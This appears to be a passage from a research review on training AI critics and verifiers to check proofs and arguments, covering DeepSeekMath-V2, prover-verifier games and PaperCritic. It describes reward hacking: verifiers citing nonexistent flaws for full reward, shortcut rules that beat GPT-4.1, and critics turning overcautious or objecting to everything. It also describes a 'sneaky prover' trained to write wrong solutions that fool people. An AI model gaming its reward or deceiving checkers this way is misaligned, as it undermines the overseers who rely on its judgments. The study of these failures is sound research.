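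In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) also rewarded a model for correct verdicts. After training, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54% on one set of competition proofs. They also tested the model on solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions were wrong. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the model became better calibrated and learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, but did not get much better at following the mathematics.

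Mahdavi and colleagues also wrote a rule that judges proofs without any mathematics. It rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts it if the proof contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects everything else. On a widely used test set, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because AI models often got geometry wrong and OpenAI's stronger models tended to separate sections with hyphens.

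Rewarding critics for the explanation as well as the verdict should discourage such shortcuts. Kong and colleagues trained their proof verifier this way. It rejected 72% of invalid proofs, compared with 67% when they rewarded only the verdict, and accepted about 66% of valid ones either way. The test had 94 proofs, so the improvement amounts to fewer than five.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own objections

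Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system to address this problem, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a severe omission.

They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 therefore got the full reward, even if none of the problems it listed were real.

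To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which is also 0, 0.5 or 1.

Suppose a proof leaves out an essential case and also contains a harmless slip in notation, and experts give it 0. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the rules work out as follows:

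| Problems the verifier reports | Score it gives the proof | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing case | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An algebra error that doesn't exist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The missing case and the nonexistent error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the slip in notation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the slip in notation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The meta-verifier doesn't penalize missed flaws, because it is instructed to accept a report that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the experts' score penalizes the verifier for overlooking the missing case. The verifier can also earn full marks by reporting one fatal flaw, so it gains little by looking for a second.

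The second check made the verifier's objections more truthful, raising the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores for proofs were no more accurate than before. The gain in truthfulness may be somewhat inflated, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward.

Shao and colleagues used both models to train a prover, which writes a proof and then evaluates it. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the evaluation for 24%. A prover that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct receives nothing. Before this training, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws.

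As the prover improved, the verifier needed harder examples. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of a serious problem, and a 1 if it confirmed none of the reported problems. In the last two rounds of training, these scores replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

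The automatic labels are especially risky for structural flaws. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of omission, every proof with that omission gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept such proofs as sound.

The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts checked those proofs, so the training produced a good prover. Shao and colleagues don't report which kinds of flaws the verifier catches, and competition proofs are much shorter than research papers or safety cases.

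### Rewarding a critique for what happens next

Another approach is to reward the critic when its critique leads to a better revision. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic comments on a program, another model rewrites it, and the critic's reward depends on whether the new program passes its tests. For work that a computer can't test, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) bases the reward on whether a judge prefers the revision to the original.

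These rewards can make critics too conservative. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only through revisions encouraged authors to leave their answers alone, which is a safe habit when most first answers are right. The remedy was to train the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones before rewarding it for helpful advice. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses a related problem by basing the reward on how the answer changed, so that correcting a wrong answer earns a different reward from leaving a right one alone.

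A revision reward can teach a critic to find a flaw only if fixing the flaw changes the test results or the judge's verdict. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic trained on the results of running code reduced every type of bug in the study. The largest reductions were 34% for errors in importing or calling other software, and 28% each for crashes and for errors in data types or numbers. Many of these errors appear as soon as the program runs. A critic trained this way would learn nothing from a badly designed program that passes all its tests.

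Suppose the critic of the safety argument objects that all the tests were run in support chats. The author could improve the argument by narrowing its conclusion to support chats. Or the author could add a sentence claiming that servers pose similar risks, and a careless judge might prefer that version and reward the critic for it. The argument most needs tests on servers, which a model that only rewrites text can't run. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding critics for advice that a particular author model can carry out. This makes sense for improving drafts, but it could discourage a critic from saying that an argument can't be saved without new evidence.

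### Training authors to write checkable arguments

Changing how authors write may be easier than training a critic to cope with anything they produce. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Two provers are rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepts, but the "helpful" prover's solutions must be correct and the "sneaky" prover's must be wrong.

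As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

The sneaky prover is useful for training because it exploits whatever the verifier currently misses. If the verifier overlooks missing cases, the prover can learn to leave cases out, and the verifier then trains on those solutions. But this training requires someone to know which solutions are wrong, which is easy when a problem has a known answer and much harder when the argument is about whether a model is safe.

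Authors can also learn to show how their arguments fit together. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a model trained to state each step's conclusion, the earlier steps it uses and the rule of logic that connects them. A line-by-line critic can then find some structural flaws by checking a single step, as in Lamport's structured proofs.

### Critics that are paid for each flaw

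If training rewards a critic for each known flaw it mentions and doesn't penalize other comments, the critic's best strategy is to complain about everything. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured what happens with and without a penalty. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to an AI conference and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each was sound, meaning its premises are correct, and substantive, meaning it raises a moderate or significant concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. Only 27% were both.

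They then trained a small model to review papers. Its reward combined precision, the share of its comments that were both sound and substantive, with recall, the share of the known good criticisms that it covered. They also trained versions with one part of the reward missing:

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47% | 51% |
| No check that comments are sound | 13% | 53% |
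| No check that comments are substantive | 53% | 35% |
| No credit for covering known criticisms | 65% | 10% |

Without the soundness check, the model covered about as many good criticisms but also made many bad ones. When it got no credit for coverage, it learned to make only a few safe comments. The severity check mattered less; removing it lowered recall but not precision.

With the full reward, the small model's combined score was 45. Claude Opus 5 scored 39, with higher recall but much lower precision. Training on papers also helped in a test on contracts with planted legal conflicts, where recall rose from 15% to 37% and precision hardly changed.

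The training also gave the model some odd habits. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its comments contained the words "can you", as in a request for more evidence, up from none. These comments were sound more often than the others, presumably because requests contain few claims that could be false. Complaints about inconsistent notation also rose, from 0.3% of comments to 9.5%, but these were sound much less often. In one, the model suggested correcting an equation by replacing it with an identical one. So penalizing false objections reduces them but doesn't eliminate them.

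The reward in this study comes closer than most to judging the whole argument, because an AI first lists each paper's main claims and evidence, and the severity of a criticism depends on the claim it threatens. But the critic never has to produce such a list, so it could learn which complaints usually count as serious without working out how the paper's argument fits together. The results also depend heavily on AI judgment, since GPT-5.4 supplied the quality labels and graded the main test, though a different AI grader gave similar results. Seven experts each compared the trained model's review of one paper with a review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five preferred the trained model's.

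Other researchers use simpler remedies. *ProCrit* (2026), which deals with sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, gives its critic no reward for feedback that leads to no visible improvement. Some critics don't develop the problem at all. The critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) marked 23% of steps as wrong, compared with a true share of 19% according to automatic labels, and its developers saw no sign that it was gaming the reward.

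### Training on planted structural flaws

Researchers could use the test that varies distance, type and severity to train critics. The critic would review two versions of the teaching study, one that contradicts itself about the exam questions and a sound one. It would have to explain how the two passages conflict in the flawed version, without claiming that such a conflict exists in the sound one.

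The reward should depend on both reviews together. If the researchers rewarded each correct verdict separately, a critic that objected to everything would be rewarded half the time. If they rewarded the critic only when both verdicts in a pair were correct, it would get no reward, and a critic that flipped a coin for each verdict would be rewarded a quarter of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues score step labels in a similar way. For a flawed proof, they multiply the share of good steps that the model recognizes by the share of bad steps that it recognizes, so a model that calls every step good gets no reward for its step labels.

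The same model should write both the original and the altered version of each argument, or the critic may learn to spot the altered sentence by its style. Researchers should also keep some types of flaw out of the training data. If a critic trained only on contradictions also got better at finding missing premises, that would be much better evidence of a general skill than a higher score on new contradictions.

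Nobody appears to have trained a critic this way on long arguments in prose, but several projects have used parts of the method. Yang and colleagues hid key steps in correct proofs and had models fill them in, which often introduced subtle gaps. They also had models rephrase correct proofs, which produced mostly sound AI-written proofs. *Aegis* (2025) starts with successful runs by teams of AI agents and alters an agent's input or output so that the run fails. This gives a sound and a faulty version of the same run, with a known cause for the failure.

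Kong and colleagues showed that training on too few sound proofs can make a verifier reject valid ones. When they added more expert-annotated proofs to the training data, most of them flawed, their verifier rejected 80% of invalid proofs but accepted only 57% of valid ones. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that stronger models had approved. The verifier then accepted 81% of valid proofs and still rejected 77% of invalid ones.

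Critics trained on planted flaws may still fail to catch real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on multiplication and sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors followed by corrections. The researchers studied which errors models tend to make and planted similar ones, but the models didn't learn to correct their own errors. The method might work better for critics, because criticizing someone else's argument is a different task from correcting your own.

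Rewarding the reconstruction itself would be more direct. Researchers could start with an argument map, have a model write it up as a long report with one link missing, and ask the critic to recover the map and mark the gap. Betz and Richardson trained their small model in a similar way to fill in missing premises, but not to judge whether those premises were true. A critic trained to do both would have to show the overseer which premises its verdict depended on.
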